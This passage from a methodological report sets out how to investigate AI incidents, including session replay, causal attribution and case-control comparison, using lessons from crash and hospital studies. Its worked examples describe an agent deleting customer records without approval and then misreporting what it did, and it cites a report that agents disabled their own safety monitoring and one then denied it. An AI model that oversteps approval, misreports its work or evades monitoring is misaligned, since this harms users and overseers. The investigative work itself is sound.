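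Investigators then build a timeline. In an OpenClaw transcript, each command has an identifier that also appears on its result, so they can match each action the agent attempted to its outcome. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing the transcript with the runtime logs too, because a command that appears only in the logs may mean that someone altered the transcript. Investigators also need to check who wrote each message, because when OpenClaw delegates work to a second agent, its instructions appear in the second agent's transcript as if a user had written them.

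For each important action, Gruber and Hilgert ask whether the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous request, or the agent started it on its own. They also allow for cases where nobody can tell. In the wholesaler's case, the agent derived the deletion from an ambiguous request.

### Rerunning the incident

Investigators can use a good record to rerun the session. One way is to play it back, feeding the recorded responses through the agent's software without calling the model. *Chronicle* (2026) did this for six recorded failures, and each came out the same in all 20 repetitions. Playback helps check that the record is complete, but it can't show what else the model might have done.

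To rerun the incident, investigators have to send the recorded input to the live model many times, because language models choose their words partly at random and the results vary. The agent must work on a copy of the database, or it could delete the wholesaler's records again. In this case the copy is imperfect, because the investigators have to invent replacements for the 600 records that nobody could recover.

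The table shows the results of 200 runs under each set of conditions. The investigators change one thing at a time and compare the result with the first row.

| Conditions | Runs in which the agent deleted records without approval |
|---|---|
| As recorded, from the start of the session | 46 (23%) |
| As recorded, but starting just after the agent wrote its plan | 162 (81%) |
| Standing instruction restored | 4 (2%) |
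| Records clearly labelled as live customer data | 44 (22%) |
| Previous version of the model | 12 (6%) |
| Newer version of the model | 3 (1.5%) |

The deletion certainly happened, and the 23% is an estimate of how often the agent would delete records without approval under the same conditions (the 95% interval is 17% to 29%). The second row shows that the outcome was largely settled once the agent had written a plan that left out approval. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues more generally for resampling a model's reasoning from chosen points instead of interpreting a single run.

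A few reruns could easily mislead the investigators. If they restored the standing instruction, ran the session once and saw the agent ask for approval, they might think they had found the explanation, even though the agent would have asked 77% of the time without that change. Even five runs under the recorded conditions would have a 27% chance of producing no deletion.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a placebo to address this problem. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a proposed correction, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which is the placebo, and subtract its success rate, so that the correction gets no credit for successes that would have happened anyway. The placebo is needed because agents often recover without help. The researchers retried 124 clean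 failures twice, and only 78 met their standard for a systematic failure, which was at least two failures in three attempts.

Canale and Soulis then discarded failures that the agent corrected in more than 20% of the placebo runs. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would make an incident study's sample less representative, because many real incidents are rare failures of heavily used systems. If a session leads to a deletion once in 10,000 runs, an investigator who reran it 200 times would have only about a 2% chance of seeing another deletion. Failing to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that the record is wrong, and the case should stay in the sample.

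### When the rerun doesn't match

A rerun can also differ from the original because the investigators haven't restored everything that mattered. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes restoring a recorded run up to a chosen point and running it live from there. The restored part is reliable only if the surrounding software behaves the same way each time it receives the recorded results and the investigators have reset or isolated any outside data it depends on.

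These conditions are hard to meet, as Liu and Lu (2026) found in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They took 71 failed runs by an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code without calling a model. With the documented settings, they got the same printed output, database changes and test results for only 42 runs. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 runs matched. Without that reset, most of the 26 additional runs had differed only in printed text, but four had left different data in the database.

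Some differences didn't show until the next step. In one case, two reconstructions matched on all these checks. Liu and Lu then requested a password reset with the same command in both and got the same reply, but the two databases now held different data because the random number generators had been in different states. Investigators who report that a rerun "matched" should therefore specify what they compared.

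Reconstructing an incident is hardest when the model is no longer available. Here, the vendor switched its product to a newer model on 10 March, but investigators can still use the old version until June, while it remains available to business customers. After that, they would need the developer to run an archived copy. If the developer refused or had kept no copy, they could test a related model, but the result would describe only that model. In the table, the newer version deleted records in 1.5% of runs and the old version in 23%, so the newer version's result is very weak evidence of how the old one behaves.

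Even when a version with the right name is available, the developer may have changed it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They note that the EU AI Act's logging rules point towards such a record but don't define it. Until developers offer it, investigators should run the first batch of replays as soon as they select a case, because replaying needs few resources compared with the rest of the investigation and may be impossible a few months later.

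### What each level of access can support

Investigators may have full access to a model and the records of how the developer built it, partial access through logs and settings, or access only to what the system produces. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call these white-box, grey-box and black-box access. In their hypothetical example, an AI financial assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer concludes with high confidence that poisoned training data caused this. The firm using the assistant concludes with medium confidence that a suspicious document in its files wasn't enough to cause the behaviour. A regulator who sees only outputs can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but can't determine why.

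Three investigators of the wholesaler's case would also reach different conclusions.

| | Outputs only | Partial access | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A consultant hired by the wholesaler | The agent's vendor | The model's developer, working with the vendor |
| Evidence | The visible chat, the database's own change log, and the product as now sold | Also the assembled text, tool logs, settings and the same model version | Also the weights, earlier versions and training records |
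| Supported conclusion | The agent deleted 6,200 records without asking | The standing instruction was missing, and restoring it makes such deletions much rarer | The latest model update also made such deletions more likely |
| Still unknown | Whether the instruction reached the model | Why the model tends to delete records when the instruction is missing | Exactly which part of the update was responsible |

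The consultant could easily go beyond the evidence and reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose they give the same request to the vendor's current product 50 times, and it asks for approval every time. That wouldn't show that the manager had approved the deletion or switched off the safeguard, because the consultant tested the newer model in short sessions that included the standing instruction.

The vendor can see that the original session was much longer. Its software had summarised the conversation to fit the model's limit, and the summary left out the instruction. OpenClaw marks such summaries in its transcripts, and Gruber and Hilgert advise investigators to look for them.

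The developer can compare the model with its predecessor, which deleted records without approval in only 6% of runs. It can also examine what changed inside the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work in which OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after a problematic round of extra training. They began with the internal features whose activity differed most between the two versions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that results from such methods are indicators and don't prove a cause.

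An investigator with full access to a model can still lack important evidence about an incident. Without the vendor's logs, the developer wouldn't know that the instruction had gone missing and might blame the update for everything. An investigator who sees only outputs can also be very confident about some findings. The consultant knows that the agent deleted 6,200 records because the database logged each deletion independently of the agent. A report should therefore give a level of confidence for each finding, based on the evidence behind it, rather than one level for the whole investigation.

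### The agent's own account

In its last message on 3 March, the agent told the manager that it had removed 2,100 duplicates. The database's change log shows 6,200 deletions. The next day the manager asked the agent why, and it replied that it had thought the records were test data.

Investigators should treat such answers as testimony. In a real case, OpenAI found that agents running on its models had weakened its safety monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An answer can also be unintentionally false. An agent questioned the next day typically has at most a transcript, so it has to interpret the record much as an outsider would.

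The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence because it dates from the time of the incident, but it may be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues note that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and *Thought Branches* found that a hint can steadily influence the reasoning without the model mentioning it. Investigators also may not have the original text, since Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini returned only summaries.

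Investigators can test an explanation by checking what it predicts. Anthropic researchers give the example of a model that makes a coding error, supposedly because some parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. In the wholesaler's case, if the agent took the records for test data, labelling them as live should make deletions much rarer, but the rate only fell from 23% to 22%. With 200 runs of each kind, the investigators can't rule out a reduction of up to about nine percentage points, but even then the agent's explanation wouldn't account for most of the deletions.

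*Why did my model do that?* recommends a similar approach, based on practice investigations of worrying behaviour. The investigators read the model's reasoning to form hypotheses, then tested them by making careful changes to the prompt or environment. They warn that it can be hard to know what a change has altered. For example, labelling the records as live might also make the agent more cautious in general. The tests are still necessary because behaviour alone doesn't reveal a motive. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can result from simple confusion.

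### Interviewing people and protecting others

The logs don't show what the manager expected, whether anyone had noticed earlier problems, or what losing 600 customers' records did to the business. Investigators should interview the manager within days, along with whoever set up the agent, whoever looked after the backups, and the vendor's support staff. They should also talk to some of the customers, who may have missed deliveries without knowing an AI system was involved.

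Investigators should let each person tell the story before showing them any logs, so that the logs don't influence what they remember. When investigators do show the manager something, they should start with what was on the screen at the time. Gruber and Hilgert found that, with some models, OpenClaw hides the reasoning and tool calls from the user, so the manager could truthfully report never seeing a warning that appears in the full transcript.

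Users also have evidence that companies lack. According to Ezell and colleagues, this can include the permissions users gave an agent, their account settings and the software installed on their computers. Investigators should ask for this evidence early, because a user whose agent has just deleted important records will probably change the settings at once.

The logs contain information about people who never agreed to take part, in this case thousands of customers. In other cases, they may include friends, patients or children whom a user mentioned. OpenClaw's stored copies of Telegram messages can also include the sender's name, username and account number within the text. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping fuller versions for investigators who need them.

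Careless redaction can destroy evidence. If someone blacked out all the phone numbers, nobody could see that the agent had confused branches with the same number. The investigators should instead replace each number with a code and use the same code wherever that number appears. For replays they need text as close as possible to the original, since changing it could change the agent's behaviour, so they should run these on a secure system and take away only the results. (Which records they can legally demand, and what they must keep confidential, depends on who runs the study.)

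### How wrong a careful reconstruction can be

Crash researchers have checked their reconstructions against recorded measurements. CISS investigators estimate how much a vehicle's speed changed in a collision by entering measurements of the crushed metal into a program. Many cars also store this speed change in an event data recorder. Watson, Bonugli and Greenston (2023), in *Frontal Crash Reconstruction Compared to Event Data Recorders*, compared the estimates with the recordings for 1,739 vehicles in frontal crashes from 2017 to 2021.

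| Speed change according to the recorder | Average error of the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 km/h | Too high |
| 16 to 24 km/h | 10% too low |
| 24 to 32 km/h | 19% too low |
| Above 32 km/h | 25% too low |

The reconstructions were 20% too low overall, based on a line fitted through all the crashes. Recorders make errors too, but US rules require them to be accurate to within 10%, and earlier laboratory tests found errors of 6% to 7%. Watson and colleagues work for a private firm, but earlier comparisons for the predecessor of CISS also found underestimates, ranging from 2% to 27%.

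The error carried over into estimates of injury risk. Crashes that caused serious or worse injuries had an average speed change of 57.1 km/h according to the recorders but only 44.7 km/h according to the reconstructions. Researchers who relied on the reconstructions would therefore underestimate how severe the crashes that caused serious injuries were. For someone wearing a seat belt in a crash with a speed change of 56.3 km/h, the estimated risk of serious injury was 14.4% based on the reconstructions and 7.1% based on the recorders.

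CISS couldn't have fixed this by investigating more crashes, since the errors mostly went in the same direction. Weighting wouldn't have helped either. Investigators discovered the problem only because they had an independent measurement for some of the same crashes.

An AI incident study could include a similar check. For cases with complete logs, investigators could give one team only the interviews and visible outputs, ask them to reconstruct the incident, and compare their account with the logs. If, for instance, these teams consistently underestimated how many warnings users had seen, investigators would know to distrust such estimates in cases without logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their procedure on a collection of real investigations, so this kind of test is badly needed.

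### A case file that records what is unknown

At the end, the investigators complete the same form for every incident. This is part of the file for the wholesaler's case.

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| How was the case selected? | From the severe stratum, with a 1 in 5 chance | Sampling record | Established |
| What happened? | The agent deleted 6,200 records without approval | Database change log | Established |
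| Did the standing instruction reach the model? | No | Vendor's copy of the assembled text | Established |
| Which model was running? | The version named in the log | Vendor's log, not confirmed by the developer | Probable |
| What reasoning did the model write? | Summary only | Vendor's log | Partly known |
| Can a rerun reproduce the deletion? | Yes, in 46 of 200 runs | Replay on a copy with 600 invented records | Established for the copy |
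| Why was the newest backup so old? | No finding | The backup contractor declined an interview | Unknown, access refused |
| Did anyone see an earlier warning? | No finding | Runtime logs deleted before selection | Unknown, evidence lost |

The form should distinguish "no" from "unknown". In their replays, Liu and Lu record each comparison as a match, a difference or unknown, so a check they couldn't complete doesn't count as a failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want reports to document any gaps in access.

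Suppose investigators complete 100 equally weighted files. They find that the standing instruction was missing in 30 cases and present in 50, and they can't tell in the other 20. If the form had no "unknown" option and they entered "no" whenever they found no evidence that the instruction had reached the model, they would report that it was missing in 50% of cases. Dropping the unknown cases would give 37.5%. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

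The form should also record why something is unknown. If most of the 20 gaps exist because logs expired, investigators can ask vendors to preserve logs sooner, but asking earlier won't help if most exist because one vendor refused to hand its logs over.

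## Working out causes and rates from the investigated cases

To decide whether the missing instruction caused the wholesaler's loss, investigators have to estimate what the agent would have done with the instruction, which they can do from the reruns. Restoring the instruction cut the deletions from 46 in 200 runs to 4, a reduction of about 91%. That is also a fair estimate of the chance that the instruction would have prevented the deletion in the wholesaler's case.

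The previous version of the model deleted records in only 12 of 200 runs, so by the same reasoning, keeping that version would have prevented 74% of the deletions. The two figures add to 165% because either change would have prevented many of the same deletions. A form that makes investigators divide 100% among the causes of an incident would therefore give a misleading answer.

### When nobody can rerun the case

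Investigators can't rerun a person's life to see what would have happened otherwise. In an invented case, a 34-year-old man died by suicide after four months of conversations with a chatbot. He had recently lost his job and had attempted suicide once before. Nine days before his death, he told the chatbot he intended to end his life. It replied with sympathy but didn't urge him to get help, and a safeguard that should have shown him a crisis line number failed.

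Whether the chatbot caused his death depends on the alternative used for comparison. Five reviewers estimate the chance that he would have been alive three months later under each of three alternatives.

| Alternative | Most useful evidence | Reviewers' estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He had no chatbot | His earlier attempt, the job loss, and whom else he confided in | 5% to 40% | 20% |
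| The chatbot urged him to get help | After his earlier attempt, he called his sister when a nurse suggested it | 15% to 50% | 30% |
| The safeguard worked | How often users who see the crisis line contact it | 20% to 60% | 35% |

The first figure is the lowest because the chatbot may also have helped him in earlier months, when he had few other people to talk to. Someone deciding whether such products do more harm than good needs the first figure, while a developer deciding what to fix needs the other two.

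A study can give its conclusion about cause as a probability, whereas a court hearing one of the wrongful-death lawsuits that Mengesha and colleagues mention has to reach a verdict. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017), four physicians reviewed each of 480 deaths and rated from 0 to 100 the probability that standard care would have kept the patient alive until discharge.

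The average rating was 5.7, which implies about 27 preventable deaths if the ratings were accurate on average. Only 2.6% of the ratings were above 50, the equivalent of about 13 deaths. Counting only the deaths that were "more likely than not" preventable would therefore have halved the total.

An AI study should likewise multiply each case's probability by its weight and add up the results. If 20 equally weighted deaths each had a 30% chance of being avoided, the best estimate is six avoidable deaths, although counting only deaths above a 50% threshold would give none. But nobody can check these probabilities against the truth, so the total is much less certain than a count of what the chatbot wrote.

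### The last failure before a crash

Road safety researchers have seen how counting a single cause per crash can mislead people, as happened with NMVCCS, the American on-scene survey. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, explains that the survey team treated each crash as a simple chain of events. The *critical pre-crash event*, such as a car crossing the lane line, made the crash imminent. The *critical reason* was the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in the chain.

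For each crash, the researchers normally assigned one critical reason to a driver, a vehicle, the road or the weather. They listed other circumstances, such as tiredness or a wet road, as associated factors without judging whether these had contributed to the crash.

In one of the report's examples, a woman driving a pickup truck in the rain accelerated to pass a minivan, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had almost no tread left, and she had felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers recorded driving too fast for the conditions as the critical reason and the tyres as an associated factor. With better tyres she might have kept control at the same speed, but the crash still counted as a driver error. In another example, a driver went through a stop sign completely hidden by leaves and branches, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road.

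After weighting, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) attributed the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, vehicles in 2% and the environment in 2%, with the other 2% unknown. NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as a finding of fault. It adds that researchers inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss internal faults.

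Many people ignored the warning. According to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, state transport agencies and the US Department of Transportation began to claim that 94% of serious crashes happened "due to human error", often when promoting automated vehicles. NHTSA's own website repeated the claim. A Maine resident cited the figures to the state legislature as evidence against vehicle safety inspections, although the researchers who produced them had never inspected the vehicles in detail.

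In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called the claim dangerous because it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility. NHTSA removed the claim within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

### Why the 94% doesn't mean human error causes crashes

The word "serious" was already wrong, since 48% of the drivers in the survey's crashes were unhurt.

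The larger problem is how studies define a cause. Hauer (2019), in *Crash Causation Studies*, points out that in the last moment before a crash, only the road users involved can prevent it. Researchers who look for the cause in that moment will therefore almost always find a road user. Earlier US studies put the driver's share at 92.6% in 1979 and, for crashes involving large trucks, at 87% in 2006. These results may agree mostly because the studies used similar definitions. Braun and Randell (2020) likewise trace the idea that human error is the main cause to the codebooks and procedures of such studies.

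Better sampling would not have helped, because weighting hardly changed the result. Before weighting, investigators had assigned the critical reason to drivers in 5,096 of 5,471 crashes, or 93%.

Hauer also objects that these definitions leave out anything that contributed by being absent. In an example from the truck study, an SUV turned left at traffic lights and a tow truck hit it. The critical reason was that the SUV's driver had failed to look, or had looked and not seen the truck, and the researchers listed no environmental factor. Some traffic lights stop oncoming traffic before drivers turn left, while others leave drivers to find a gap. If researchers don't record which kind was in use, they can't work out how many crashes the safer kind would prevent.

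Even when a driver made the decisive mistake, the best remedy may have nothing to do with drivers. *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019) argues that a remedy need not be directly linked to the stated cause. For instance, a median barrier can stop a car from crossing into oncoming traffic whether its driver was asleep, drunk or swerving to avoid a dog.

Replacing the driver might not prevent 94% of crashes either. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reviewed more than 5,000 of the same crash files and coded all the driver-related factors in each. Mistakes in perception alone accounted for 23% of crashes, and incapacitated drivers for another 10%. The researchers assumed automated vehicles would prevent both kinds of crash. The other two thirds might still happen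 unless the vehicles also drove more cautiously than people do.

Lie and Tingvall (2024), in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures*, recommend dropping the term "causation" because a focus on single causes draws attention away from reliable measures such as seat belts and roundabouts. Hauer (2020), in *Crash causation and prevention*, considers it important to know how often each cause occurs, provided that researchers define "cause" appropriately. Hauer's position seems more useful for AI incidents, because a developer choosing among ten possible safeguards needs to know which would have helped in the most cases. The dispute is not settled, and *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, still asks whether in-depth studies of crash causes are helpful.

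### Blaming the model or the user

If investigators coded only the last failure in each AI incident, their definition of a cause would again decide the result, and they could reach it without reading the logs. They would blame the model for the wholesaler's lost records because the agent ran the delete commands. They would blame the user in the suicide case because the last act was his own.

Companies would also have an interest in where investigators stop tracing the causes of an incident. A vendor whose software dropped an instruction would benefit if they stopped at the model, and a chatbot's developer would benefit if they stopped at the user. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent's cognitive errors are closest to the incident but arise from system and contextual factors, which are the ones companies and users can change.

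In two fatal 2024 crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partially automated driving system, neither the drivers using it nor the system braked or steered just before impact. The NTSB looked beyond that last failure and found that the drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, also called for stronger safety standards and better oversight of such systems.

### Coding several factors

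European crash investigators use the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method (DREAM) to record more than one cause of a crash. According to *Crash Investigations*, the method covers both the failure at the time and place of the crash and the earlier failures that made it possible. For example, a wheel may come loose when the driver swerves because a mechanic fastened it badly weeks earlier.

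*Causation patterns and data collection blind spots* applied DREAM to 28 fatal crashes at intersections in Norway. Drivers who were turning often had trouble seeing the other vehicle while dealing with demanding traffic. Drivers going straight had less trouble seeing, but largely expected the turning driver to give way. These patterns suggest improving the view at intersections or separating turning traffic from through traffic. Neither measure would be obvious if the crashes had been recorded only as "driver error".

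An AI study could give investigators a fixed list of factors and have them mark each as present, absent or unknown. The list should include the lack of safeguards such as an approval step, a recent backup or a check by a person, because investigators may otherwise not think to record something that wasn't there. For each factor present, they should also estimate the chance that the harm would have been avoided without it.

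For each factor, the team can then add up the weights of the cases where it was present. It might find that missing approval steps played a part in 45% of incidents and excessive permissions in 60%. The figures can total more than 100% because an incident can involve more than one factor, as in the wholesaler's case.

### How far investigators agree

Two investigators can read the same file and code it differently. *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* (2010) tested this by giving seven coders from different European countries the same four crashes. Medical researchers have run similar tests. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) had a hospital committee review 50 records of patients who had died, without seeing its own earlier findings. *Avoidability of hospital deaths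 and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) had trained doctors review 3,400 deaths in English hospitals, 486 of them twice. The table gives Cohen's kappa where available (0 means no more agreement than expected by chance).

| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors contributed to a crash | 83% on average (74% to 94%) | – | *The intercoder agreement when using the Driving Reliability and Error Analysis Method* |
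| Whether medical care harmed the patient | 82% | 0.64 | Klein and colleagues |
| Whether that harm was preventable | 65% | 0.32 | Klein and colleagues |
| Whether the death was probably avoidable | – | 0.45 | Hogan and colleagues |

Reviewers agreed fairly well on what had happened but much less on whether someone could have prevented it. When a different doctor presented the case to Klein's committee for its second review, kappa for preventability fell to 0.03, though that figure comes from very few cases.

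Disagreement is a particular problem when the outcome is rare, because a few mistaken judgements among many ordinary cases can greatly inflate the count, as with AI reviewers' false alarms. Kobewka and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated preventable deaths for this reason.

Averaging several independent judgements improves reliability. Hogan and colleagues considered five or more reviewers per case necessary for high reliability, but didn't have the resources for that many. In Kobewka's study, reliability was 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. The standard formula for averaging gives only about 0.39 for four reviewers, so 0.68 may be too high. Discussion between reviewers may help less than one would expect. Klein and colleagues cite a study in which it raised kappa only from 0.36 to 0.40.

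An AI study probably can't afford five reviewers for every case. It could use two for most cases and five for those with the largest weights, and publish the agreement rate for each question on the form. If kappa is 0.3 for "would a different reply have prevented the harm?" and higher for "did the chatbot mention a crisis line?", readers will know to trust the answers to the first question less.

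### Hindsight

Reviewers who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how easy the ending was to foresee. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a classic paper) found that telling people an outcome made them judge it more likely and changed which facts they considered relevant, and that they were largely unaware of the effect. *Using case vignettes* found that hindsight also affects how physicians judge emergency cases.

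In the suicide case, a message such as "I'm so tired of everything" looks like an obvious warning once the reader knows that the man died. But many users write similar messages and come to no harm, and a chatbot that treated each one as an emergency might drive away people who wanted to talk.

The team could measure hindsight bias by copying the design that Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*. They gave groups of doctors the same case with different endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident. Some of the team's reviewers could read transcripts that stop before the outcome, mixed with transcripts from users who came to no harm. If these reviewers rate the chatbot's replies much less harshly than reviewers who know the outcome, hindsight probably explains some of the difference.

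Reviewers can also be too lenient. The share of deaths that Hogan's reviewers considered avoidable fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012/13. Better care might explain this, but so might sicker patients, a reworded question or a growing reluctance to criticise other doctors. An AI study that compares years should therefore mix old and new cases and hide the dates from its reviewers.

### Why harmful cases need a comparison group

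Incidents alone can't show what raises the risk of harm, even if they are coded perfectly. In NMVCCS, about 18% of drivers were doing something besides driving just before the crash, most often talking to a passenger or on the phone. That figure is evidence of a higher risk only if fewer than 18% of drivers who arrive safely do such things. The survey investigated only crashes, so it doesn't have the rate for those drivers.

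A *case-control study* compares harmful events (the cases) with similar events that did no harm (the controls). Conversation length is an obvious factor to test, because several of the publicised suicides followed thousands of messages. Investigators could test it by comparing, say, 200 harmful conversations with 200 harmless ones on the same subject, from the same provider, week and model version.

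| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Very long | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| Shorter | 80 (40%) | 160 (80%) |

The odds that a harmful conversation was very long are 120 to 80, or 1.5. For a harmless one they are 40 to 160, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 6, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 9.4.

When harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so very long conversations would be about six times as likely to do harm as shorter ones. When harm is common, the odds ratio overstates the ratio of the risks. If 30% of conversations on the subject did harm, 56% of the very long ones and 18% of the shorter ones would be harmful, so the very long ones would be only about three times as likely to do harm.

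The two-phase sample described earlier already contains possible controls, because reviewers read thousands of conversations that turned out to be harmless. But the team must weight them, because the screen didn't flag most harmless conversations, and the ones it did flag are unusual. If the screen tends to flag long conversations, the flagged controls will be longer than normal, and without weights the odds ratio for length will be too low.

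Investigators should also examine the controls as thoroughly as the cases. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* describes a review that covered patients who had died and, by the same process, a small number of survivors. In an AI study, this would mean interviewing some users who came to no harm, to check whether the apparent warning signs in harmful cases are just as common among them.

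### What else could explain the odds ratio

People in severe distress may both write more and be more likely to receive a harmful reply. Longer conversations would then be harmful more often even if length itself had no effect. The table divides the same 400 conversations by how distressed the user was at the start.

| User at the start | Harmful: very long | Harmful: shorter | Harmless: very long | Harmless: shorter | Odds ratio |
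|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely distressed | 111 | 37 | 24 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Not severely distressed | 9 | 43 | 16 | 144 | 1.9 |
| **All** | **120** | **80** | **40** | **160** | **6.0** |

Among users with similar levels of distress, the odds ratio is only about 2. Most of the original association arose because severely distressed users were more likely to have both harmful conversations and very long ones. The team has to measure distress at the start, because a long and harmful conversation could itself increase a user's distress. Adjusting for distress measured at the end would then hide part of the harm.

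Some other explanations would remain even after this adjustment:

- A harmful reply may keep the user talking, so that the harm causes the length.
- Reviewers may be more likely to notice harm in long conversations, or to rate them as more harmful.
- A longer conversation contains more replies, and any of them can go wrong. If every reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, a conversation with 120 replies is about six times as risky as one with 20, even though the chatbot is no worse at the end than at the beginning.

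The last explanation affects the choice of remedy. Asking the user to start a new conversation should help if the chatbot gets worse as a conversation goes on. But if every reply is equally risky, it will help only if the user then talks less.

The odds ratio also affects the estimate of how many harmful conversations a developer could prevent. If the association is causal and the risk ratio is 6, removing the extra risk of very long conversations would prevent 60% × (1 − 1/6), or half, of all harmful conversations. With a ratio of 2, it would prevent 30%. A provider could test whether any of the association is causal by randomly offering some users a fresh start after a set number of messages and comparing the results.

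### Drivers who were not at fault

Crash researchers often lack a comparison group because nobody records all the drivers who didn't crash. One solution, called *quasi-induced exposure*, uses crashes between two cars in which only one driver was at fault. The drivers not at fault were involved by chance, so they should roughly resemble everyone on the road at the time. If teenagers make up 15% of the drivers at fault and 5% of the others, they cause about three times as many crashes as their share of traffic would suggest.

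A study published by the FHWA, the US highway agency, found such techniques promising, but they depend on knowing who was at fault. Two national crash databases don't record this, according to a report hosted by Adept Driver, a driver-training company. In an earlier analysis of one of them, the researchers could identify a likely at-fault driver in only about half of two-vehicle crashes. The drivers not at fault may also be unrepresentative, since alert drivers sometimes avoid a collision that another driver would have caused.

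Most AI incidents have no equivalent of the other driver, because a harmful conversation usually involves only one chatbot. The nearest substitute may be a failure that affects AI systems regardless of how well they work. For example, a payment service might go down for an hour and interrupt purchases that AI agents are making for their users. If 70% of the interrupted purchases involved vendor A's agents, A probably handles about 70% of such purchases. If A's agents made only 50% of the harmful purchases, they cause harm less often than average. This method would work only if the payment service recorded which agent made each purchase, and if A's customers were no more likely than others to shop at that hour.

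A provider can count use of its own systems directly from its logs. A substitute measure is mainly useful for comparing companies that won't release their figures.

### Choosing what to divide by

The team calculates a rate by dividing a weighted count by exposure, and the two must cover the same events. For example, NMVCCS excluded crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., so dividing its total by all the miles Americans drive would give a rate that is too low.

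Users, conversations and completed tasks are all reasonable measures of exposure, but they can give opposite results. These are invented figures for two AI assistants over one month.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Users | 1 million | 2 million |
| Conversations | 20 million | 10 million |
| Completed tasks | 5 million | 8 million |
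| **Harmful conversations per 1,000 users** | **10** | **4** |
| **Harmful conversations per 1,000 conversations** | **0.5** | **0.8** |
| **Harmful conversations per 1,000 completed tasks** | **2** | **1** |

A looks safer per conversation, but B looks safer per user and per task. A's users need four conversations to complete a task, while B's need 1.25. A's inefficiency therefore lowers its rate per conversation, because every failed attempt that does no harm adds to the number of conversations.

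As with the unit of study, the right denominator depends on the purpose. Conversations suit a developer working on replies, and tasks suit a business choosing an assistant for a particular job. A health authority is more likely to want a rate per person, in which case it should count people in the numerator too. If A's 10,000 harmful conversations involved only 2,000 users and B's 8,000 involved 7,000, then 2 in 1,000 of A's users had a harmful conversation, compared with 3.5 in 1,000 of B's. By that measure A looks safer again, although its affected users average five harmful conversations each.

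The two assistants may also attract different people. If far more of A's users are in distress, a higher rate of incidents per user might be poor evidence of how well A treats them. The team can reduce this problem by comparing the assistants within each type of conversation, such as those in which a user mentions suicidal thoughts.

The sample's uncertainty carries over into every rate. Suppose the 95% interval is 8,000 to 15,000 harmful conversations for A and 6,500 to 12,000 for B. Per 1,000 users, that gives 8 to 15 for A and about 3 to 6 for B, so A's rate is clearly higher. Per 1,000 conversations, it gives 0.4 to 0.75 for A and 0.65 to 1.2 for B. A's rate looks lower, but the intervals overlap, so this difference is much less certain. The team should choose its main denominator before it sees the results. Otherwise, a company that wanted to look safe could choose whichever one favoured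 its product.

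## Who would run the study, with what powers and at what cost

A company that chose the denominator for its own incident rate could make its product look safer, so someone outside the company should make such choices. But the company holds the logs, and the people harmed can refuse to talk. Whoever runs a study of AI incidents has to be independent of the providers and still get cooperation from them and from the people harmed.

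### How crash investigators get cooperation

CISS investigators depend on people who help voluntarily and without payment, according to NHTSA's *Investigation-Based Crash Data Studies* (2022). Technicians get to know the tow yard operators and ask them for access to vehicles. Hospitals may share records with the agency, but the injured person has to agree, and technicians see only the part about the crash. Helping takes a police force in the sample about three minutes a week, a hospital ten minutes per record and a tow yard five minutes per visit.

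NHTSA also removes most reasons to refuse. Interviewers never discuss who was at fault. By law, the agency can publish reports on crashes only if they don't identify individuals. The public files contain more than 700 data elements per crash but leave out names, the exact date and the location. NHTSA reports that 228 of the 233 police jurisdictions in the sample cooperated in 2019.

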